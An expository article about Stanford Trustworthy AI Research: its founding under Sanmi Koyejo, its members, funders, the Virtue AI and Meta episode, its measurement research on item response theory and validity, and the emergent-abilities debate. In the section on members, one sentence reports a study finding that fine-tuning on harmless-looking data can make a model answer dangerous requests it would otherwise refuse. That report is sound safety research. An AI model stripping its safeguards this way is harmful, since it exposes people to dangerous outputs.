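# Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR): its founding, people and research

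## How the lab began and who works in it

Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) is the research group that Sanmi Koyejo leads in Stanford University's computer science department. Its members study how to measure what AI systems can do and how far people can trust them. Much of their recent work concerns language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. The group drew wide attention in 2023 with a paper about metrics, the rules that turn a system's outputs into a score, such as the share of answers that are exactly right. The paper argued that the apparently sudden jumps in what language models can do come largely from the choice of metric.

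STAIR's August 2025 summary, *Research Topics*, divides the group's work into the science of measuring AI, the effects of AI on society (fairness, privacy and learning from people's preferences), and applications in healthcare, policy and industry.

### From Texas to Stanford

Koyejo came to machine learning indirectly. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, then a master's and a doctorate in the same field at the University of Texas at Austin. In an interview with The Africa I Know, a site that profiles African scientists and professionals, he said he had arrived in Texas planning to work on control systems. He switched to wireless communications because many of the new engineering faculty worked on it, and he took his first machine learning courses only to build better cognitive radios, which sense the frequencies around them and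 adapt. He and his first doctoral adviser then decided they were a poor match, and after leaving that lab he turned entirely to machine learning. He told the site that he would not have picked the field if he had not failed.

He then spent three years at Stanford as an engineering research associate in the psychology department. After that, he started his own lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he became an associate professor. He continued to study brain imaging there. One of the earlier papers that STAIR still lists, from 2020, is about statistical models of how brain regions connect.

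Koyejo gave the interview while on leave from Illinois to work at Google, and said he would move to Stanford in September 2022. He had also spent time with Google in Accra, Ghana. His older *Bio*, on an Illinois web server, lists him in the Brain team, then one of Google's main AI research groups, and gives the lab's focus as neuroscience and healthcare. The lab's present emphasis on measurement came later. Koyejo joined Stanford as an assistant professor and kept an adjunct post at Illinois. According to Stanford Engineering's *Sanmi Koyejo*, he went to Stanford because it is among the strongest universities in machine learning and AI.

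Koyejo's move to Stanford is the best date for the lab's beginning, since a group with Stanford in its name can hardly be older than its leader's appointment there. Some of its members, though, worked with Koyejo before the move. University of Illinois' *Brando Miranda* shows that Miranda, now a STAIR doctoral student, started a doctorate in 2018 with Koyejo as adviser, and Stanford University's *Brando Miranda* gives autumn 2022 as the date of admission there. The lab also counts among its doctoral alumni Gaurush Hiranandani and Cong Xie, who were publishing with Koyejo in 2019 and 2020. Hiranandani worked on identifying which metric a person wants, and Xie worked on training a model across many computers when some of them send back false results. Koyejo therefore brought to Stanford a research programme that was already several years old, along with at least one of the people working on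 it.

He was general co-chair of NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and sits on the board of the foundation that runs it. Since 2021 he has been president of Black in AI, an organisation with roughly 5,000 members that works to bring more Black researchers into AI, largely through mentoring and help with graduate applications. His awards include the United States government's Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers.

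### The group in 2026

In August 2026, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research listed six postdoctoral researchers and sixteen doctoral students on its team page. It also listed seven master's students, four visiting students, two undergraduates and two doctoral students on rotation, who try out a lab before choosing an adviser. The page is undated and lists one master's student twice, so the counts are a rough guide to who was there that summer. Koyejo says he has supervised more than fifty students over his career.

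Rylan Schaeffer is the first author of the 2023 paper and one of the lab's most prolific members. His speaker biography on Underline, from just before his Stanford doctorate, lists a master's degree at Harvard, a job as a data scientist at Uber, research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an internship at Google DeepMind. His early papers were mostly on neuroscience and statistics, many of them with Ila Fiete of MIT. Several concern grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Other researchers had reported that artificial neural networks develop similar cells when they learn to navigate, and Schaeffer and his co-authors tried to separate the real effect from artefacts of how the networks were set up. In a 2022 paper they warned that deep learning models of the brain do not yield scientific insight without careful analysis.

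That habit of re-examining celebrated results carried over to language models. Schaeffer's publications include a satirical 2023 paper about a model that gets perfect benchmark scores because it trained on the test questions, followed by several serious papers on how much such leaks distort scores in practice. He has also studied "model collapse", the feared decline in quality when new models train on text that earlier models wrote. In a 2024 paper with Matthias Gerstgrasser and others, he argued that the decline is avoidable if synthetic text is added to the real data instead of replacing it. In 2025 he was first author of a position paper proposing that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques. His co-authors included Joshua Kazdan, Miranda and Andy Haupt, all of STAIR. The lab's site still listed Schaeffer as a fourth-year doctoral student in August 2026.

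Brando Miranda, the second author of the 2023 paper, has moved furthest towards mathematics. He took his bachelor's and master's degrees at MIT, the latter under the theorist Tomaso Poggio, and stayed on as a research assistant until 2018. At Illinois he worked with Koyejo on meta-learning, training a model to learn new tasks from a few examples. He now works on formal mathematics, above all in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On his home page, *Brando Miranda*, he describes research on proving theorems in Lean and on autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics or code into a form that Lean can check. He is also co-founder and president of Stanford AI for Lean, a research community in this field.

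This bears on the lab's main concern. The usual benchmark for AI-written code runs each program on sample inputs, and a program that passes can still fail on other inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. Miranda and his colleagues built VeriBench to test whether AI systems can write code in Lean together with proofs that it is correct, and he is a co-author of a 2026 preprint, *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. Someone must first state in formal terms what the program ought to do, however, and a proof of the wrong statement is worth little. Another of his benchmarks, Putnam-AXIOM, tests university-level mathematical reasoning, and he has worked on keeping such tests reliable when a model may have seen the questions in training. Miranda's curriculum vitae, with citation counts from May 2026, gives 2026 as the expected date of his doctorate.

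The other members work on a wide range of subjects. Sang Truong looks for ways to test language models reliably at lower cost. Truong and Haupt, a postdoctoral researcher, wrote an online textbook with Koyejo, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, and Koyejo teaches a course with the same title. Zachary Robertson studies what happens when one language model grades another's work, a common practice that is often justified by little more than impressions. Anka Reuel works on the technical side of AI governance and was first author of a long 2024 survey of its open problems. Kazdan has written with Schaeffer on synthetic data. In a 2025 paper, Kazdan and colleagues showed that further training on harmless-looking examples can make a model answer dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Suhana Bedi reviews how medical researchers test language models for healthcare. Youssef Allouah,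 also a postdoctoral researcher, works on removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model.

Some of the lab's most noticed recent papers came from people who have since left. Angelina Wang, a former postdoctoral researcher, was first author of a study of fairness that won a 2025 outstanding paper award from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for research on language and computing. Olawale Salaudeen wrote several papers with Koyejo on whether a model will still work on data unlike its training data, and whether the standard benchmarks for this are sound. Berivan Isik led work with Google researchers on predicting how well a language model will do a practical task, such as translation, from the amount and kind of its training data.

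### Collaborators, centres and funders

The group has several recurring outside collaborators. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Bo Li, a specialist in AI security, worked with Truong and Koyejo on more efficient testing. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, was the senior author of Bedi's review in the medical journal *JAMA*. The law professor Daniel Ho co-wrote Wang's fairness study. He also runs Stanford's RegLab, which works with government agencies and lists Koyejo as a faculty affiliate. Ho and Koyejo also co-wrote, with many others, a 2025 article in *Science* on basing AI policy on evidence. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, is connected to the group chiefly as a business partner, along with Li.

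The lab has ties to a good part of Stanford's AI establishment. Koyejo lists seven affiliations on his home page, including the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Institute for Human-Centered AI, Liang's center, the Center for AI Safety, a center for AI in medical imaging and the life-sciences institute Bio-X. At the Center for AI Safety, he works on adversarial weaknesses, which are ways someone can deliberately make a model fail. His work at the Institute for Human-Centered AI concerns the role people should have in designing and deploying AI systems, and the institute also funds the lab.

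The lab lists public agencies, private foundations and AI companies among its funders. The public agencies are the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health. The NSF has, for example, funded a project in which Koyejo and colleagues aim to improve breast cancer screening and narrow the gaps in outcomes between groups of patients. They are building tools that don't require hospitals to hand over their data. The foundations are the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. The Schmidt grant supports work on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data or computing budget. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Sanmi Koyejo*, Koyejo wants to extend these formulas to choices made before and during training, such as the mix of data and the share of synthetic text, and to predict a model's safety as well as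 its performance.

The companies on the list are Google Research, Microsoft Research and OpenAI, and Microsoft and Google also provide computing through their cloud services. These companies build the kind of system that the lab evaluates. For example, DecodingTrust, a large 2023 study in which Koyejo and Schaeffer took part, tested the trustworthiness of OpenAI's GPT models. Schaeffer has also worked at Google, Google DeepMind and Meta's generative AI group, and co-wrote Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models with very many other people.

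Company funding is common for university machine learning labs, because their experiments need more computing power than most departments own, and it is not evidence that a sponsor has shaped a result. The lab names its funders without listing amounts or projects, so readers can't tell from the list which company paid for which paper. That information would be useful because the lab evaluates other people's systems.

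### Virtue AI and Meta

Koyejo's closest tie to industry was Virtue AI, a company he co-founded with Li and Song that sells AI security tools to other businesses. Some of the tools automatically attack a customer's AI system to find its weak points, a practice known as red teaming. Others monitor the system while it runs and block what it should not do. Koyejo's *Bio* page has separate versions for academic, medical, industry and other readers, and the industry version lists the company first and his Stanford post second.

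In June 2026 Meta hired all three, along with other Virtue AI staff, for Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its most advanced models. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, which drew on an internal memo, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research. Meta hired the team without buying the company, a type of deal that had become common among AI firms. It did not disclose the terms.

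Koyejo kept working at Stanford after the hire. In late August, TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026), an entry in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, described him as director of STAIR and as someone with a crucial part to play in shaping FAIR. Meta had cut FAIR's staff heavily the previous autumn. For a time, Koyejo was therefore on the staff of a company that makes language models while heading a university lab that assesses them. He spoke to the magazine about the gap between a model's test scores and its performance in use. He wanted a hospital, a school district or a regulator to be able to ask whether a given test means anything in its own setting, and to get an answer "with an error bar".

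On October 2, 2026, a little over three months after news of the hires broke, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, attributed this to clashing work styles and said that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs would keep working on AI safety, alignment and the risks of the most advanced models. Virtue AI had earlier worked with Meta's competitors Anthropic and OpenAI, and with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that sets technical standards.

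Stone gave the company's account, which is too general to show whether the disagreement had anything to do with safety. His statement covered the Virtue AI hires as a group, and Koyejo's own status with Meta since then is not public. According to TIME, Koyejo was still director of STAIR in late August. An undated Stanford Engineering profile also describes him as an assistant professor and the group's leader.

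## What the lab means by measuring AI

In November 2023, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research named two recent highlights of its work. One was federated learning, in which sites such as hospitals or phones train a model together without sharing their data. The other was metric elicitation, which identifies the metric a person wants by asking which of two systems' results they prefer. Language models did not have their own heading. By August 2025, the lab described its purpose as developing "measurement-theoretic foundations for trustworthy AI systems". It put "AI Measurement Science" first and moved both 2023 highlights to a list of earlier research.

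Koyejo's interest in measurement predates the new label. In his interview with The Africa I Know, before he moved to Stanford, he said he was interested in which quantities researchers single out and how that choice shapes the way they frame and solve a problem. The early work dealt with programs that had one clear job, and the difficulty was deciding which mistakes mattered most. A language model has no single job, so researchers must also ask what a test score is evidence of.

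### Which mistakes matter

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, such as patients with and without cancer. It can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. Many classifiers estimate each patient's risk and flag everyone above some threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Accuracy, the share of patients sorted correctly, treats the two errors as equally bad, though few doctors would consider them so.

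Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 4. For a patient with risk p, flagging has an expected harm of 1 − p, since the alarm is false with that probability, and not flagging has an expected harm of 4p. Flagging is better when 4p is larger than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At a risk of 30%, the expected harm is 0.7 with flagging and 1.2 without it, so flagging is better. At 10%, it is 0.9 with flagging and 0.4 without it, so not flagging is better.

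The calculation also works in reverse. A doctor whose ideal threshold is t must think a missed cancer is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so finding the threshold is enough to find the metric. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure based on this. Instead of naming a number, the doctor compares two classifiers by their counts of correct and mistaken diagnoses and picks the one she prefers.

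In its simplest form, the search starts with five thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the doctor compares each with the next. She prefers classifiers whose thresholds are closer to her ideal on either side of it, so her answers show where to look next. The doctor in the example prefers 25% to 50%, which puts her ideal below 50%, so the next round uses 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50%. Each round halves the range, and five rounds, or about twenty comparisons, narrow it to roughly three percentage points.

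Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can improve on that rate. They also allowed for mistakes when two classifiers look almost equally good to the doctor. Further rounds reduce part of the resulting error, but not the part that comes from her uncertainty in these cases. A more elaborate version of the method recovers metrics that are ratios, such as the F-measure, a common score that combines missed cases and false alarms.

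In their experiments, they chose a metric, had a program answer according to it, and checked that the search recovered it. This tests the algorithm but not whether people can make the comparisons. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tested that with ten people, using breast cancer data and charts of each classifier's results. None could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, which is a good argument for asking people to compare classifiers instead. The weights the search recovered imply that six of them considered a missed cancer six or seven times as bad as a false alarm, two about twice as bad, and two about thirty-one times as bad.

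Each person then made fifteen more comparisons. The recovered metric predicted more than 85% of the choices for nine of the ten people, and 73% for the tenth. Ali and colleagues did not test a rival method, and a crude rule such as "prefer whichever classifier misses fewer cancers" might have done nearly as well. Half the participants also reported no knowledge of healthcare. The spread in their answers raises a harder problem, since a hospital whose doctors disagree by a factor of fifteen still has to choose one threshold, and it cannot decide whose metric to use just by recovering each doctor's.

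### Ability and difficulty

Researchers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a metric. Running them has become expensive. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that one run of HELM, a large Stanford collection of benchmarks, on thirty models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models. The open models took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Testers can save money by using a sample of the questions, but a model may score well because its sample was easy.

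Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. If their ability is one point above the difficulty, the chance is 73%.

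Suppose model A gets 73% of a set of easy questions right, all of difficulty −1, and model B gets 62% of a set of hard questions right, all of difficulty 1. Model A has the higher score, but by the formula its ability is 0, one point above the difficulty of its questions, while B's is 1.5, half a point above the difficulty of its own. If both models answered the same questions, all of difficulty 0, A would get about 50% right and B about 82%.

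The correction works only if both sets of difficulties are on one scale, and placing them there normally requires many models to answer every question. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) predicted difficulty from the text of each question instead. They collected results for 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, some testing abilities and others safety. They used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to turn each question's text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the list. Testers can then add a new question to the collection before any model has answered it. The predicted difficulties accounted for the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way. "Amortized" refers to the work of building the predictor, which testers do once and spread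 over all later questions.

The largest savings in the paper come from a different step, adaptive testing. A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, so the tester picks each new question to match the current estimate of the model's ability. Compared with random selection, this cut the number of questions needed for the same reliability by 53% on average and by up to 86%. Truong and colleagues measured this on 200 simulated test-takers with randomly drawn abilities. Real models don't follow the formula as closely, so their savings could be smaller.

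Truong and colleagues also compared their ability estimates with average scores. They scored a model on fifty questions and tried to predict which of fifty others it would get right. They measured the probability of ranking a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance. Item response theory reached 0.78 and the average score 0.5. This comparison overstates the advantage of item response theory, because an average gives the same forecast for every question and so cannot rank them. A fairer test used sets of a hundred questions chosen to be easy or hard. The ability estimates stayed close to the value from the full dataset, while the averages were often far from it.

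The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Truong and colleagues tested this by fitting a single ability per model across all 22 datasets, which scored 0.83 on the same ranking measure for held-out answers. Fitting a separate ability for each dataset raised the score to 0.87. The gap is small, but much of the predictive power comes from knowing which questions are hard, so even a poor description of the models could score well.

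When the assumption of a single ability fails, the errors affect particular users. Imagine a model with an ability of 1 in law and −1 in arithmetic. A single estimate of 0 would predict that it answers half of the medium-difficulty questions correctly in both subjects, but it would actually answer 73% correctly in law and 27% in arithmetic. An adaptive test could make this worse if it happened to choose mostly arithmetic questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis, a statistical check of whether results on a benchmark's questions are consistent with a single ability. This check requires each model's result on each question, not just a published overall score.

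### What a score is evidence of

A precise estimate may still measure the wrong thing. Truong and colleagues could predict the ability of 67 models fairly well from the amount of computing used to train them. They suggested that "ability" might measure how well a model matches the internet text it learned from, and that hard questions might be those unlike anything in that text. They left this idea for later research, but if it is right, a high score is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems.

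Psychologists discuss this problem in terms of validity, the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Other researchers had already applied validity to AI, mostly to help people design better tests. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues instead start from the claim someone wants to make and ask whether existing results support it. They distinguish between a criterion, which testers can observe directly (such as accuracy on a textbook's exercises), and a construct, which testers can only infer (such as mathematical reasoning). The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs.

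Their running example is a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone who concludes that it can reason has five kinds of validity to consider:

| Kind of validity | Question about the Olympiad result |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the problems cover enough of what reasoning involves? |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an accepted measure of reasoning, or predict later results? |
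| Construct | Do the problems test all parts of reasoning, and nothing else? |
| External | Does the success carry over to other settings and formats? |
| Consequential | What happens if developers aim for this score? |

Salaudeen and colleagues contrast the claim about reasoning with a modest one, that the system can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook. They consider the modest claim reasonable because Olympiad problems often use undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That reason is doubtful, since the contest's problems are meant to be solvable without university mathematics. Judging validity therefore takes knowledge of the subject as well as of statistics. The modest claim may well be true, but their support for it is weak, and giving the system the textbook exercises would test it better.

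Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by four of the same researchers, reduces the framework to asking what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite as proof of general reasoning. Such claims can have legal weight because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk and therefore carry heavier obligations.

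The framework sets no score above which a claim counts as valid. Salaudeen and colleagues regard validation as a process that never quite finishes, and two careful readers could apply their questions to the same benchmark and disagree. Researchers also dispute what validity is. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the main professional bodies in educational and psychological testing, which hold that validity depends on how people interpret and use a test, while the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and others treat it as a property of the test.

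Weidinger and colleagues, among them Koyejo, Salaudeen and Angelina Wang, argue that better tests also need better institutions. They draw on older fields of safety testing, where evaluators track what happens in use, revise their measures and have organisations to enforce them. After the launch of the COVID-19 vaccines, for example, reports of side effects revealed a heart inflammation that mostly affected young males, and health authorities changed the dosage advice for that group. Car safety ratings at first covered only the people inside the car and later added pedestrians and cyclists. AI evaluation has few such practices, and by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

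The comparison with medicine is limited because a drug stays the same after approval, while companies revise their models every few months and people use them for purposes no tester foresaw. Truong and colleagues measured four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark and found ability scores from −0.63 to 0.99. By their formula, on a question that the best version passed half the time, the worst would pass about one time in six. A report on one version could therefore mislead people who use the next. Weidinger and colleagues call generative AI unusually open-ended and unpredictable, and conclude that it needs monitoring in use as well as testing before release.

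The vocabulary has spread beyond the group. On its programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences, one of the lab's funders, calls for evaluations with construct and predictive validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests the construct validity of fifty-six benchmarks by checking whether those for the same ability give similar results and whether those for different abilities give different results.

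### When the model has seen the answers

Memorisation threatens validity because a model that saw a question in its training data may answer it correctly without being able to solve it. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Putnam-AXIOM* with 522 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. They wrote programs that produce altered versions of 100 of these problems. One problem from 2011 is to count the points in a grid with coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral, and the answer is 10,053. One altered version renames the variables and extends the grid to 4680. The same method solves it, but the answer changes to 23,398, so a model that repeats the memorised answer gets it wrong.

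OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest of the models Gulati and colleagues tested, with 41.9% on the full set, but it did worse on the altered problems. The researchers report the drop as 19.6 percentage points in their summary and 17% in their results. Eighteen other models also did worse, but the drop was clearly larger than chance for only ten of them. When the researchers trained a model on the original problems, its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on those problems and from 12% to 33% on the altered versions.

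Most of the gain did not carry over to the altered problems. Some of the gain that did may also come from memorisation, because 63 of the 100 alterations change only names and wording and keep the original answer. The gap between the two versions shows memorisation only if they are equally hard. Gulati and colleagues intended them to be, but changing a number to a larger one can make the arithmetic harder.

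The researchers also proposed a second metric, which looks beyond the final answer. It feeds a model the reference solution piece by piece and counts how often the model correctly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Among the open models, Gemma-7B scored highest on this metric but solved under 5% of the problems. The metric penalises a valid proof that differs from the reference solution. A model that had memorised the reference solution would also score very well, so the metric is a poor guard against memorisation, the problem that the altered questions address.

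The scores are now out of date. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have improved a good deal since. A new contest paper is a good safeguard against memorised answers, and altering the problems in older benchmarks gives some of the same protection.

### An answer with an error bar

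Koyejo told TIME in August 2026 that a hospital should be able to get an answer with an error bar. His standard was medicine, where he said clinical trials "have biomarkers with known predictive validity". Blood pressure is a useful biomarker because researchers have followed large numbers of patients and know how well it predicts strokes. He also mentioned auditing, whose standards have been tested by real failures.

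Item response theory can already estimate the uncertainty in a model's ability score. A question that a model has probability p of getting right adds p(1 − p) to the information about that model, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred questions that the model has a 50% chance of getting right give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. If the estimated ability is 0, the 95% range runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, which corresponds to a 40% to 60% chance of getting a question of medium difficulty right. This calculation treats the difficulties as known, so errors in predicting them from text would widen the range. Changes in the instructions or settings given to the model would also widen it, and Truong and colleagues list these among the influences their method leaves out.

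A hospital also needs to know how well a model's test result predicts its performance with that hospital's patients and staff. Truong and colleagues suggest that their ability estimates can carry over from one hospital to another where average scores may not. Their experiment did not test this, because they drew both sets of fifty questions at random from the same collection. A second hospital might have different patients, records and uses for the model, and a single ability estimate could then be a poor guide to performance there. Estimating the error in predicting hospital performance from test scores would require both the scores of several models and records of how those models performed in many hospitals, but Truong and colleagues had only the scores.

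## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Large models are expensive to train, so developers also want to predict how well one will do before training it. They do this by training small models and extrapolating. This works well for a model's average error in predicting the next token, because scaling laws for that error hold over many orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks are much harder to predict.

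*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected the most striking cases of abilities that appeared suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then their scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. If abilities do appear this way, a larger model could acquire a dangerous one that tests of smaller models gave no sign of.

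### How steady progress can look like a jump

In STAIR's best-known paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue instead that sudden jumps in ability can come from the choice of metric. They assume that the error per token falls smoothly as models grow. Scores then rise sharply under a metric that needs every token right, but gradually under one that gives partial credit. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2023.

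Their model of this is short. Suppose the error per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so that it equals (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The error here is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the right token, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. For an answer of L tokens:

exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

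With answers of five tokens, the two metrics give these results:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact-match accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each step down the table removes one wrong token on average, but accuracy rises by 14 points at the first step and 42 at the second.

Small tests make improvement look more sudden than it is. A model with an accuracy of 3% will more likely than not score zero on twenty questions, which makes it appear to lack the ability altogether. Large gaps between model sizes have the same effect. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could use only four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so almost any rise in accuracy between those two would look abrupt.

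The formula for accuracy assumes that a mistake in one token does not make a mistake in another more likely. The researchers acknowledge that this is false, but defend it as an approximation that produces curves like the published ones. The assumption is substantial, since one error in carrying a digit can make several digits of a sum wrong. If a model always got either all five tokens right or all five wrong, exact-match accuracy would equal p, and the strict metric would not make the curve any sharper.

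### Whether the error on each task falls smoothly

Scaling laws describe an average over a large and varied body of text. Little of that text is relevant to any given task, so the error on the task could stay flat and then drop without visibly changing the average. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, gave an example in his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He showed that the error per token itself has a large kink on a test of transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet.

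Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such kinks systematically. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them throughout training on twelve English and Chinese benchmarks, and plotted the scores against training loss (the average error per token on the training text) instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

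For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, a continuous metric, and found the same threshold. This is good evidence against the premise that performance on those two exams improves smoothly, though they did not repeat the check for the mathematics problems. Past the threshold, however, scores climbed gradually, so the result is better evidence that later gains could not be predicted from early scores than that abilities appear suddenly. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their training text and how they divided it into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning sign.

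Chance may also play a part. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, with some models able to do the longer sums and others not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size, as is usual, could have seen either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

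The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the metric had not created them. They also found that models with too few layers never succeeded, whatever the seed, though this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. These results contradict part of each side's view in the debate. An individual model may really gain an ability suddenly, but the size at which it does so depends partly on chance.

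To test a more realistic case, the researchers reset the last layers of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and trained 80 copies on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mix, the copies with half a billion parameters split into two clusters. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required form, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored about as well as guessing or better. It is unknown whether large models trained from the start would split in the same way, since training dozens of them would cost far too much.

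### How much the strict metric explains

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also tried to produce an emergent ability on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden jumps there. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen threshold, the count rose sharply. In another experiment, networks improved steadily at recognising single handwritten characters but seemed to improve suddenly when they had to get a whole sequence right. These experiments show that a strict metric can create a jump by itself, but they don't establish whether this explains the published ones.

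The researchers surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many people. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. Over 92% of the cases in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests use those two metrics, because most of the jumps would appear under popular metrics whatever the cause. The researchers' better evidence is that BIG-Bench often scores one test with several metrics, and the other metrics mostly show no jump. They add that some jumps will appear by chance among so many combinations of test, metric and model family.

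Multiple-choice tests need a further explanation, because the answer is a single letter, so L is 1 and p^L is just p. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the argument about exact match in 2022 and called it incomplete for much the same reason. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that multiple-choice accuracy also changes in a step, because a question's score goes from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than the others.

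This explains a jump on one question but not on a whole exam. If models began answering different questions correctly at different sizes, the average score would rise gradually, so a sharp rise means that they began answering many questions correctly at about the same size. On MMLU, one likely reason is that models learn the multiple-choice format, which affects every question at once. That would be a real change in the model, though a less impressive one than suddenly learning 57 subjects.

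### Whether partial credit removes the jump

The 2023 paper's explanation fits very well for two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. In the paper's cleanest test, the researchers gave the GPT-3 models these problems and scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model got some exactly right, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

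Wei objects that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is of no use to them. He also considers any scheme for partial credit arbitrary. Counting tokens does give odd results, because 39 and 48 each have one wrong digit even though 39 is off by 1 and 48 is off by 10. These are good reasons to keep reporting exact match, but they don't refute the explanation, because the metric users care about most can still make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

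Wei's other examples make a stronger objection. They are BIG-Bench tests on which several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same model size as the strict metric.

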